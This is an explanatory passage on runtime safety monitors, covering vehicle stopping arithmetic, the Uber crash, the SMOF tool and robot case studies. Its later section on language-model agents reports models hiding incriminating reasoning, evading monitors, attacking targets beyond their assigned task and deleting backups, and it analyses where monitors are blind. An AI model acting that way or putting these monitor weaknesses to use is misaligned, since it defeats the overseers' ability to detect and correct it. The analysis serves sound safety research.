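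The result is a proof about the model, so someone has to check that the model matches the street. Field experience without accidents is weak evidence of this. Törngren and colleagues point out that a car may enter a dangerous state undetected and return to normal without a crash, leaving nothing unusual in the log. Deliberate trials are more informative, especially if people outside the project choose the objects, such as a child lying down, a black dog at night or a sheet of glass. Trials of the tilted scanner should include a puddle, because smooth water can reflect the beam away and make the reading disappear, just as it does at the top of a staircase. Unless the monitor receives another signal that distinguishes puddles from stairs, the designers must either accept that the robot may fall down the stairs or have it stop at puddles.

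## Whether a monitor can act in time without stopping the system needlessly

A monitor's readings must reveal a hazard early enough for an intervention to work. Designers can gain time by making the monitor react to weaker signs of danger, but it will then stop the system more often for harmless things such as puddles.

### The time budget

An intervention takes time in four steps. The sensor registers the hazard, the monitor decides to act, the brakes receive the command and build up force, and the vehicle slows down. During the first three steps, which together take t seconds, the vehicle continues at speed v. If it then slows by a metres per second every second, it travels

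d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. Suppose the robot company's driverless van travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and slows by 6 metres per second every second. Braking alone takes about 19 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the van needs about 26 metres to stop, and with a delay of 1.5 seconds about 41.

If both monitors apply the same rule and their scanners first detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, the van with the shorter delay stops almost 4 metres before reaching her. The van with the longer delay travels 22.5 metres before it starts to brake and hits her at 42 kilometres per hour.

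Speed matters even more than delay, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in which a Ford steering itself at more than 70 miles per hour at night ran into a stationary car. In both, neither the driver nor the car's own systems braked. The crashes killed three people. The NTSB concluded that these conditions were probably beyond the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. One of the crashes happened in a work zone with a limit of 45 miles per hour, and at that speed the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or lessen the impact. With the van's brakes and a delay of 0.5 seconds, a car needs just over 100 metres to stop from 72 miles per hour, but only 44 metres from 45 miles per hour.

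### Earlier warning requires prediction

For a stationary obstacle, the monitor only has to compare two distances. A pedestrian on the pavement is harder to assess because she isn't in the van's path yet. With the shorter delay, the monitor must decide when the van is 26 metres from her, or 1.75 seconds away at its present speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 2.5 metres in that time. To be sure of not hitting someone walking at that pace, the monitor must brake for anyone within 2.5 metres of the van's path, which on a narrow pavement means nearly everyone.

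To brake less often, the monitor has to predict who will step out. This requires tracking people from one scan to the next, estimating their speed and direction, and modelling how they behave. Small errors grow with the length of the prediction. If the estimate of a person's walking speed is wrong by 0.3 metres per second, her predicted position is wrong by 15 centimetres after half a second and by 90 after three seconds. The later error could be the difference between waiting at the kerb and standing in the road. Each added function also makes the monitor harder to verify, which is the conflict Jackson and colleagues described between verifiable, tolerant and sensitive monitors.

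Operating rules can reduce how much the monitor has to predict. Sterela's airport robot works only on runways closed to other vehicles, so Masson could assume that nothing would approach it faster than a pedestrian at about 5 kilometres per hour. Sterela then calculated a fixed braking distance from that speed. A van in ordinary traffic may be approached by much faster vehicles, although it can slow down when passing a crowded pavement.

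### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that checks for danger many times a second can raise frequent false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. Suppose the van's monitor makes ten checks a second, each with a 0.0001 probability of raising a false alarm. It would raise one about every 17 minutes. If a real emergency arises once in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor would brake needlessly about 3,600 times for every real emergency. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm probability of about one in 36 million per check.

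Engineers can instead require two alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 116 days of driving. The extra check takes a tenth of a second, during which the van travels 1.5 metres, so the trade-off looks very favourable.

But errors in successive checks are seldom independent. A cloud of steam above a manhole is still there a tenth of a second later. If half of all false alarms persist into the next check, the monitor still brakes needlessly about every 33 minutes. The monitor could wait a full second for the steam to clear, but the van would then need 15 more metres to stop. The second check can also miss a real pedestrian. If each check detects her with probability 0.9, and misses are independent, both detect her with probability 0.81, so the monitor may have to wait for later checks.

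### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data showed that the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and that its driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. With the braking assumed for the van, the car could have stopped within 44 metres after a delay of 0.5 seconds, or within 64 metres after a delay of 1.5 seconds, so the sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop.

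The driving system used up the time trying to classify her, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system treated her as a new object each time the classification changed, so it could not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as static. It determined a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 21 metres left. At the van's rate of braking, a car travelling at 39 miles per hour needs 25 metres to stop, even with no delay.

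The same braking over the last 15 metres would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 25 miles per hour, and the energy of the impact by more than half. But Uber's engineers had built in a delay called "action suppression" to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. They also ruled out emergency braking that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over in such cases.

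Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The system was also not designed to alert the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

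The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber deactivated both whenever its driving system was in control. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving, so they could evidently work alongside Uber's own system.

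Uber had a reason to suppress false alarms, since a car that brakes hard needlessly may be hit from behind. However, the delay came when almost no time was left to act, and the company relied on a human operator to compensate. The NTSB attributed the crash to more than the software. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

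### How SMOF derives a monitor's rules

Uber's engineers manually balanced missed hazards against needless braking, whereas SMOF, the LAAS tool for deriving monitor rules, accounts for both in one calculation. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that designers usually wrote such rules ad hoc and gave monitors very few interventions, such as an irreversible power cut. The SMOF researchers wanted to add temporary interventions that a monitor could later release.

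For a rule that a robot must stay below a maximum speed, the method works like this:

1. Engineers take a hazard from the hazard analysis and turn it into an invariant, a condition that must always hold. Here the invariant is that the speed stays below the maximum.
2. They choose variables that the monitor can observe and divide each into a few ranges. Speed might be low, within a margin just below the maximum, or too high. Too high is the catastrophic state. They also exclude impossible changes, such as a jump from low to too high without passing through the margin.
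3. They describe each intervention by its effect and by the conditions under which it works. Braking prevents the speed from rising into the next range, but only if it starts as soon as the speed enters the margin. If it starts later, the robot may already be too close to the limit.
4. The tool identifies the warning states, from which the system can reach a catastrophic state in one step, and tries out combinations of interventions for them. It abandons a group of combinations as soon as it can tell that none will work.
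5. A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, confirms that no catastrophic state remains reachable and that the rules are permissive in the strict sense, so that the robot can still get from any harmless state to any other.

In this example, the method produces a single rule, to brake whenever the speed is within the margin. The rule is obvious without a tool, but the same method can handle invariants with several variables.

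The model contains no clock, so the time budget enters only through the width of the margin, which engineers calculate separately. If they assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and the real one is 1.5, SMOF returns the same rule and the proof still succeeds, but the robot exceeds the limit. Permissiveness is similarly limited, because it covers which states the robot can reach and not how often false alarms interrupt it. A monitor that needlessly stops the robot every 17 minutes satisfies the strict requirement as long as the robot can start again.

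### The Kuka arm

In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a mobile robot from the German company Kuka. The robot, an arm on a wheeled platform, carries objects around a factory that it shares with people. One of the invariants is that the arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set speed.

Masson works through this case with two variables, speed and arm position. Speed has three ranges and the arm is either folded or extended, which makes six states. Only one is catastrophic, when the platform is too fast and the arm is extended.

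At first, the monitor could only brake. Braking whenever the speed enters the margin is safe because it keeps the platform from exceeding the maximum speed. But it prevents the robot from driving fast even when its arm is folded and the speed is harmless. SMOF therefore reported that no set of rules was both safe and permissive.

The engineers then added an intervention that blocks the arm from extending, which works only if the arm is still folded. With both interventions, SMOF found one solution:

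| | Speed low | Speed within the margin | Speed above the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | No intervention | Block the arm | Block the arm |
| Arm extended | No intervention | Brake | Catastrophic state, now unreachable |

The monitor has to block the arm from extending once the platform's speed is within the margin, before it exceeds the maximum. Otherwise the arm could extend when the speed is just below the maximum, and the brakes would act too late.

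The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded or slowly with it extended, but the company must build the arm block to the same standard of reliability as the brakes. Masson notes that a new intervention can be expensive, because it may require another actuator, or more reliable versions of existing actuators or software. She also asks whether the robot ever needs to drive that fast, since braking alone would be enough if it doesn't.

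### Four remedies when no rules work

When SMOF finds no satisfactory rules, engineers can change what the monitor observes, what it can do, what counts as safe, or what the robot must remain able to do. Masson's two case studies include an example of each.

| Change | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add or refine observations | A third laser scanner lets the airport robot distinguish low lamps from people | More equipment to build and check |
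| Add or change interventions | Blocking the Kuka arm | The new intervention must be as reliable as the others |
| Weaken the safety requirement | The Kuka robot may tilt a box in the storage area, where parts fall only a short way | The monitor permits some harm |
| Weaken the permissiveness requirement | The airport robot stops for good near a forbidden zone | A person has to move it and restart it |

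The Kuka robot's gripper carries open boxes, and parts may fall out if it tilts them too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't stop a tilted gripper from closing on a box, so the engineers first applied the tilt requirement only outside the storage area. An alternative design let the monitor lock the gripper open, and SMOF then found rules that met the original requirement everywhere.

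Masson generally prefers weakening permissiveness to weakening safety, and her thesis provides tools for doing so carefully. One shows which states a set of rules makes unreachable and which intervention is responsible. Another lets engineers list the functions the robot needs, so that SMOF no longer requires every harmless state to stay reachable. A third suggests new interventions, which engineers must assess because some may be impossible to build. She leaves changes to the observations and the safety requirement to the engineers.

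### Lessons from the airport robot

The Sterela robot carries its light sensor on a side arm that passes 15 to 20 centimetres above each runway lamp, so it has to work very close to obstacles. Its two original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the arm, from a person. A monitor with only those scanners would have had to keep the robot away from both.

The third scanner, on the side arm, resolved this, but a full stop was still too drastic because the robot would have stopped beside every lamp. Masson and the company's engineers therefore added an intervention that prevents the robot from turning further right, towards the lamps. They needed several rounds of discussion to find one that was both effective and possible to build reliably. The monitor now applies it the whole time the robot is measuring. A monitor can thus intervene constantly without being too restrictive,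 as long as the intervention leaves the robot free to do its work.

A realistic model of the case also exceeded SMOF's capacity. SMOF solved a simple model with one obstacle at a single point, which had 16 warning states. The more realistic model, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94. The ordinary search took too long, and a faster version finished in four minutes without finding a solution. Masson instead wrote the rules by hand, based on the simple model, and the model checker could still confirm that they were safe and permissive.

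Rules that work separately can also conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to accelerate when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both may apply at once. SMOF derives the rules for each invariant separately, so engineers must check the combined set afterwards. The airport robot's four sets of rules passed this check.

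### When stopping is not safe

The airport robot can also be a hazard when it is stationary, because on a runway it would be in the way of an aircraft making an emergency landing. The designers first planned for the robot to drive itself off, but rejected this because the monitor's guarantee would then have depended on the navigation, battery, sensors and motors all working. Instead, the robot continually reports its position so that a person can fetch it, and the monitor stops it if communication fails. The stopped robot is therefore safe only if a person can reach it in time.

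In the crushing accidents that Malm and colleagues studied, the robot should stop just before contact, but just after contact it should release the pressure, perhaps by backing away. The monitor therefore has to detect the contact and then be able to do something other than cut the power. It also has to determine which direction is clear, since backing away may hit somebody else.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its monitor also has limited time to act. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 10 metres per second, its monitor takes 1.5 seconds to act, and the fallback controller then reduces the rate of descent by 5 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 15 metres during the delay and another 10 before it levels out, so the monitor must start to respond at least 25 metres above the ground. The fallback controller then has to keep flying, avoid obstacles and land before the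 fuel runs out. Engineers have to verify that it can do all of this, while for a robot's brake they only have to verify that it holds.

False alarms are also more serious when no safe state exists. Close to the ground, a needless change of controller may itself endanger the aircraft, so designers can't choose a very sensitive monitor just as a precaution.

Another option is to hand control to a person. Masson describes a proposal by Durand and colleagues (2010) in which the system becomes less autonomous after a failure and a human operator takes over the lost tasks. This may work for a slow robot when the operator has plenty of time to take over. In Tempe, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to respond even if the car had alerted her as soon as it recognised the danger.

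### Widening the recoverable region

The Simplex architecture lets the main controller run the system for as long as the fallback could still recover it. If engineers underestimate the region from which recovery is possible, the fallback takes over too early and too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for a parcel robot that travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and has to stay within one metre of its planned path.

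Whether the fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path curves. A single region that is valid for every curve has to allow for the worst. Jäger and colleagues divide the curves into narrow ranges and calculate a region Aₖ for each range k before the robot goes into service. While it drives, the decision module considers only the set I of ranges that the path ahead may contain, and uses

A = ⋂ Aₖ for k in I.

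A state is in A only if it lies in every region that applies, so leaving out irrelevant curves can only make A larger. On a gentle stretch, the robot no longer has to satisfy the conditions for a sharp bend.

They also use two fallback controllers, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that usually returns to the path sooner. The main controller may continue if either could recover the robot. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in 1,000 simulated runs per design. Control switched to a fallback at an average of 41 centimetres from the path with the slow fallback alone and 44 centimetres with both, so the second fallback gave the main controller only slightly more freedom. The robot always stayed within a metre of the path.

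The decision module had to predict further ahead on the physical robot than in simulation. Before each switch, it predicts where the main controller's command will take the robot and checks whether a fallback could recover from there. In the idealised simulation, predicting one control step of 0.05 seconds was enough. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from the path. Predicting 0.25 seconds ahead still failed with every combination of fallbacks and curves. At 0.5 seconds, each fallback kept the robot within a metre of the path when used alone, but the two together failed on two of three curves. Every combination succeeded at 0.75 seconds.

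The proof did not cover wheel slip or motor delay because the mathematical model left them out. Predicting further ahead restored the missing margin, but the researchers chose how far by experiment. The combined fallbacks also failed at a setting where each had worked alone, which suggests that the extra freedom can use up a margin the designers relied on without knowing it.

The module ran well within the 50 milliseconds available, averaging 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions and taking 4.13 at most. In a final trial, a neural network that had learned from human driving steered the robot along an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, excluding the start and finish, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of the path. These results are encouraging, but three runs are far too few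 to estimate how often the arrangement would fail.

### Checking whole missions

A system can also fail without doing anything dangerous at the time. A car that skips a required checkpoint or wastes fuel may drive safely until it can no longer finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the effects of each high-level command several steps ahead. The monitor rejects a command if the car would come too close to other traffic, enter a restricted area, or not have enough fuel left to complete its checkpoints.

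They tested it in a driving simulator with faulty commands, running each design 108 times.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that violated a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The third row shows why detecting faults is not enough. That monitor detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than it did with no monitor, because the monitor often reacted too late to save the mission. Prediction increased the number of completed missions and took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

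The test conditions favoured the new monitor, since the researchers injected the kinds of fault it checks for and the Simplex version had no information about the mission. Completing a mission is also different from being safe, although entering a restricted area may be dangerous. Even with the new monitor, more than a quarter of the missions failed. Its fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which doesn't help much if the car has already missed a checkpoint.

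### What to measure

To tell whether a monitor is fast enough, engineers need to measure, for each kind of hazard, the distance at which the monitor first detects it, the delay until the brakes act, and how hard the vehicle brakes. They should use values near the worst they expect, because a monitor that is fast enough on average can still be too slow in some cases. In Jäger and colleagues' work, the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

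Suppose the company finds that the van's monitor detects nearly all pedestrians at 35 metres or more, that the delay is at most 0.7 seconds, and that the van slows by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road. At 15 metres per second, the van needs 33 metres to stop, so the monitor is just fast enough. Worn tyres might reduce the braking to 4 metres per second every second, and the van would then need almost 39 metres. The company could replace the tyres sooner or limit the van to 13 metres per second, which would reduce the stopping distance to about 30 metres.

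The company still needs to test these calculations directly by moving dummies into the van's path. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor prevents at least 99% of such collisions, it needs about 300 trials without a failure. The trials must also represent the situations the van will meet, including those in which its main controller tends to fail.

The company has to measure false alarms separately, in ordinary traffic, where real emergencies are rare. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, it needs about 3,000 hours without one. It should also record how long each intervention lasts, whether the van can then continue by itself, and how many deliveries it completes with and without the monitor. Someone has to check that the van can stand safely in every place where the monitor might stop it.

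The crash trials and the traffic trials must use the same software and thresholds. Otherwise the company could pass the crash trials with a monitor that brakes for everything and the traffic trials with one that hardly ever brakes.

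## Monitors for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions by writing text, some of which the surrounding software runs as commands, for example to read a file or change a database. The agent is the supervised system, and its monitor is often another language model that reads a record of the agent's work and judges whether something is wrong.

Suppose the robot company uses an agent to maintain the servers that hold its delivery records. A disk is nearly full, so the agent deletes a folder called "active", which it mistakes for unfinished backups. The folder held the only backups the company could use to restore its database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar example to show the limits of fixed rules. The command is valid and the agent has permission to delete files, so only the context shows that the deletion is harmful.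 A language model can take that context into account, but the model is far too large for anyone to verify.

### What the monitor can read

The company can give the monitor three kinds of record.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and logs | The agent's commands and their results | The purpose of a command, and anything outside the logged systems |
| Written reasoning | Plans and doubts, sometimes before the first harmful command | Whatever the model worked out without writing it down |
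| Activations | Internal patterns that accompany known kinds of misconduct | Kinds of misconduct missing from the examples used to train the classifier |

Logs are the best source for a separate monitor because the company's servers can record commands without the agent's help. But when an agent copies customer records to another server, the log entry is the same whether the agent is making a backup or leaking the records, so no rule based only on that entry can distinguish the two.

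Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this reasoning may reveal the purpose of their actions. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning before going beyond them. A monitor that read this reasoning could have detected warning signs before the attack.

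NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that starts with probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The probes are sensitive and raise some false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. For its most advanced training runs and internal coding work, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewer.

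OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. If the probes miss a single brief step, this sample catches it one time in 20. If they miss 45 steps and OpenAI samples each independently, the chance of catching at least one is about 90%. The sample is therefore much better at revealing repeated misses than at stopping a single harmful command.

### Why written reasoning is informative but incomplete

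A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that for hard enough tasks, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation. A monitor that reads this reasoning therefore observes part of the computation rather than only a commentary on it.

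This argument doesn't apply to harm that takes little thought, such as deleting a folder. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. If it can't do any of them, a monitor that reads the reasoning at least has something relevant to read. Innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence of safety as the model can do more of them.

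*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as promising but imperfect. It recommends using this monitoring alongside other safety methods and warns that developers' decisions could easily make the reasoning less informative.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had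 been judged unfaithful. The low percentages show that models often leave out a cause of their answers, but the rest of the text may still be useful to a monitor.

### How training changes the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader reads the model's reasoning and penalises any sign of misconduct, training may remove those signs without stopping the misconduct. Developers can avoid putting this direct pressure on the reasoning by showing the grader only the actions and results. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, provided its verdicts don't affect the score.

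OpenAI defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of it. One is how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some changes to its architecture. The other is how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

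The second measure has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' poor control as reassuring. Financial Express reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

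A model that can control its reasoning text doesn't necessarily use that control to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. But the direct evidence on Astra agrees with the indirect measures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers pushed it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

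Part of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. This suggests that Astra misbehaved less if the monitor detected the same share of misconduct in both models. But if it detected 80% of Sol's misconduct and 40% of Astra's, equal misconduct would produce the same result. A similar problem arose with Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car, where coverage measured on one version of the driver did not hold for the next. To interpret the flags, OpenAI would need to estimate the monitor's coverage for each model on tasks where the tester already knows what the model did.

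OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before producing a token, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). This lets the model do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

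There is some evidence that developers can reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning C and output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the reasoning. If a safe and an unsafe output are equally likely, H(Y) is one bit. Reasoning that settles which one will follow provides the whole bit, while reasoning that is the same in both cases provides none. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for satisfying one.

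They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The results are promising, but reasoning can predict an action well without mentioning the fact that makes it harmful. An agent might write "I will delete the folder called active" and then delete it, and the monitor would still need to find out what the folder contains.

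Developers can also use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI work in which such a model was easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less, and sometimes matched its performance. The smaller model needs more computing power, so companies that answer millions of requests have a reason to choose the larger one.

### When more information makes the monitor worse

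In an AISI test, a monitor did worse when it had more information, contrary to what advocates of access assume. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, read records of simulations in which an older model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

The monitor's performance fell when it also read the reasoning, although an ideal monitor could have ignored the reasoning and still caught 81%. OpenAI's published account doesn't give a reason for the drop or the number of records compared. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications in the reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal, so the effect depends on the case. A company can protect itself by having one monitor read only the actions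 and another read everything, and investigating if either raises an alarm. This would catch at least as much as the better monitor alone, but it would also produce false alarms from both.

AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could not easily test this because OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

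### How often language models make the same mistakes

The coding agents that wrote programs to the same specification had already shown that models from different companies can fail together. Two larger studies measured shared errors on exam questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042.

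On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual average was 60%. On the larger one, most questions had more options, and the average was 42.3%, compared with the 12.7% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is a low baseline, since some questions have one tempting wrong answer that would attract even unrelated models. But as the difficulty models show, using a monitor unrelated to the agent doesn't help if the same situations mislead both.

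Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were mistaken. In a monitor, accepting a shared mistake would be a missed hazard, and rejecting a correct answer would be a false alarm.

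Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of two models. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

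k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

k is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if the models always succeed and fail together. Suppose an agent and its monitor are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions, so c_exp is 0.82. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 90%, k is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of the questions, instead of the 1% expected with independent errors, and the monitor is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong.

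Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues correct both faults in a measure they call CAPA. They let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and redefine the observed agreement as the average over all questions of

Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o).

This is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is that of two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest equally among the wrong options. The final formula has the same form as the one for k.

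In the example, suppose each question has four options, each model is certain of its answers, and the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. They then agree on 88% of all questions, compared with an expected 81.3%. CAPA is about 0.36, which is lower than k because the models sometimes choose different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger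 Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Both studies tested models much weaker than those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, newer models share more of their mistakes. However, both studies used exam questions, and a monitor that can't solve a chemistry problem may still recognise that an agent is deleting backups. The studies are good evidence against assuming that a monitor from another company is independent, but they don't give P(M | S) for any particular agent and monitor, which the company would have to measure on records of actual violations.

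### Panels of different models

Semantic Quorum Assurance, a design by He and Yu, combines several language models so that no single model's mistake decides the outcome. An agent in this design cannot change the servers directly.

1. The agent submits a proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the evidence behind the proposal.
2. The system calculates a risk score from the number of resources affected, the privileges required, the sensitivity of the data, and whether anyone can undo the change. Missing evidence raises the score.
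3. It selects two, four or seven validators, depending on the risk. These are language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
4. Each validator examines the proposal in isolation and votes. The system weights the votes by each validator's past reliability, and validators in critical roles can veto the change.
5. A separate gate checks the signatures on the votes and carries out the change only if the panel has approved it.

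This arrangement resembles certified control because the agent has to supply evidence and a separate component decides whether to act. But certified control uses a small, verified check, while these validators are language models that can accept a bad argument. He and Yu prove that no change can bypass the gate, but they don't claim that every approved change is safe.

The panel also has to be diverse. For every pair of validators, the correlation between one misjudging a proposal and the other misjudging it must stay below a limit, which is lower when the risk is higher. The designers estimate these correlations from past cases.

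He and Yu tested the design on invented scenarios, such as pruning backups and opening firewall ports. The table gives the results for the scenarios they had not used to tune the system.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

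The panel of copies did no better than a single agent reviewing its own work. But this comparison exaggerates the value of diversity, because the copies all used a compact, fast model, while the diverse panel could also use two frontier models. The specialised roles also mattered, since unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8% when He and Yu replaced them with generic ones.

The 0.3% result is also less certain than it looks. It represents about two wrong approvals in 600 runs, from 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each. He and Yu, who work for the company behind the system, wrote the scenarios from templates, and the tuning cases came from the same templates. Only 90 of the tuning cases were clearly safe or unsafe, and these were spread over three fields of work. A validator that misjudges a tenth of them makes about three mistakes in each field, far too few for a reliable estimate of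 correlation.

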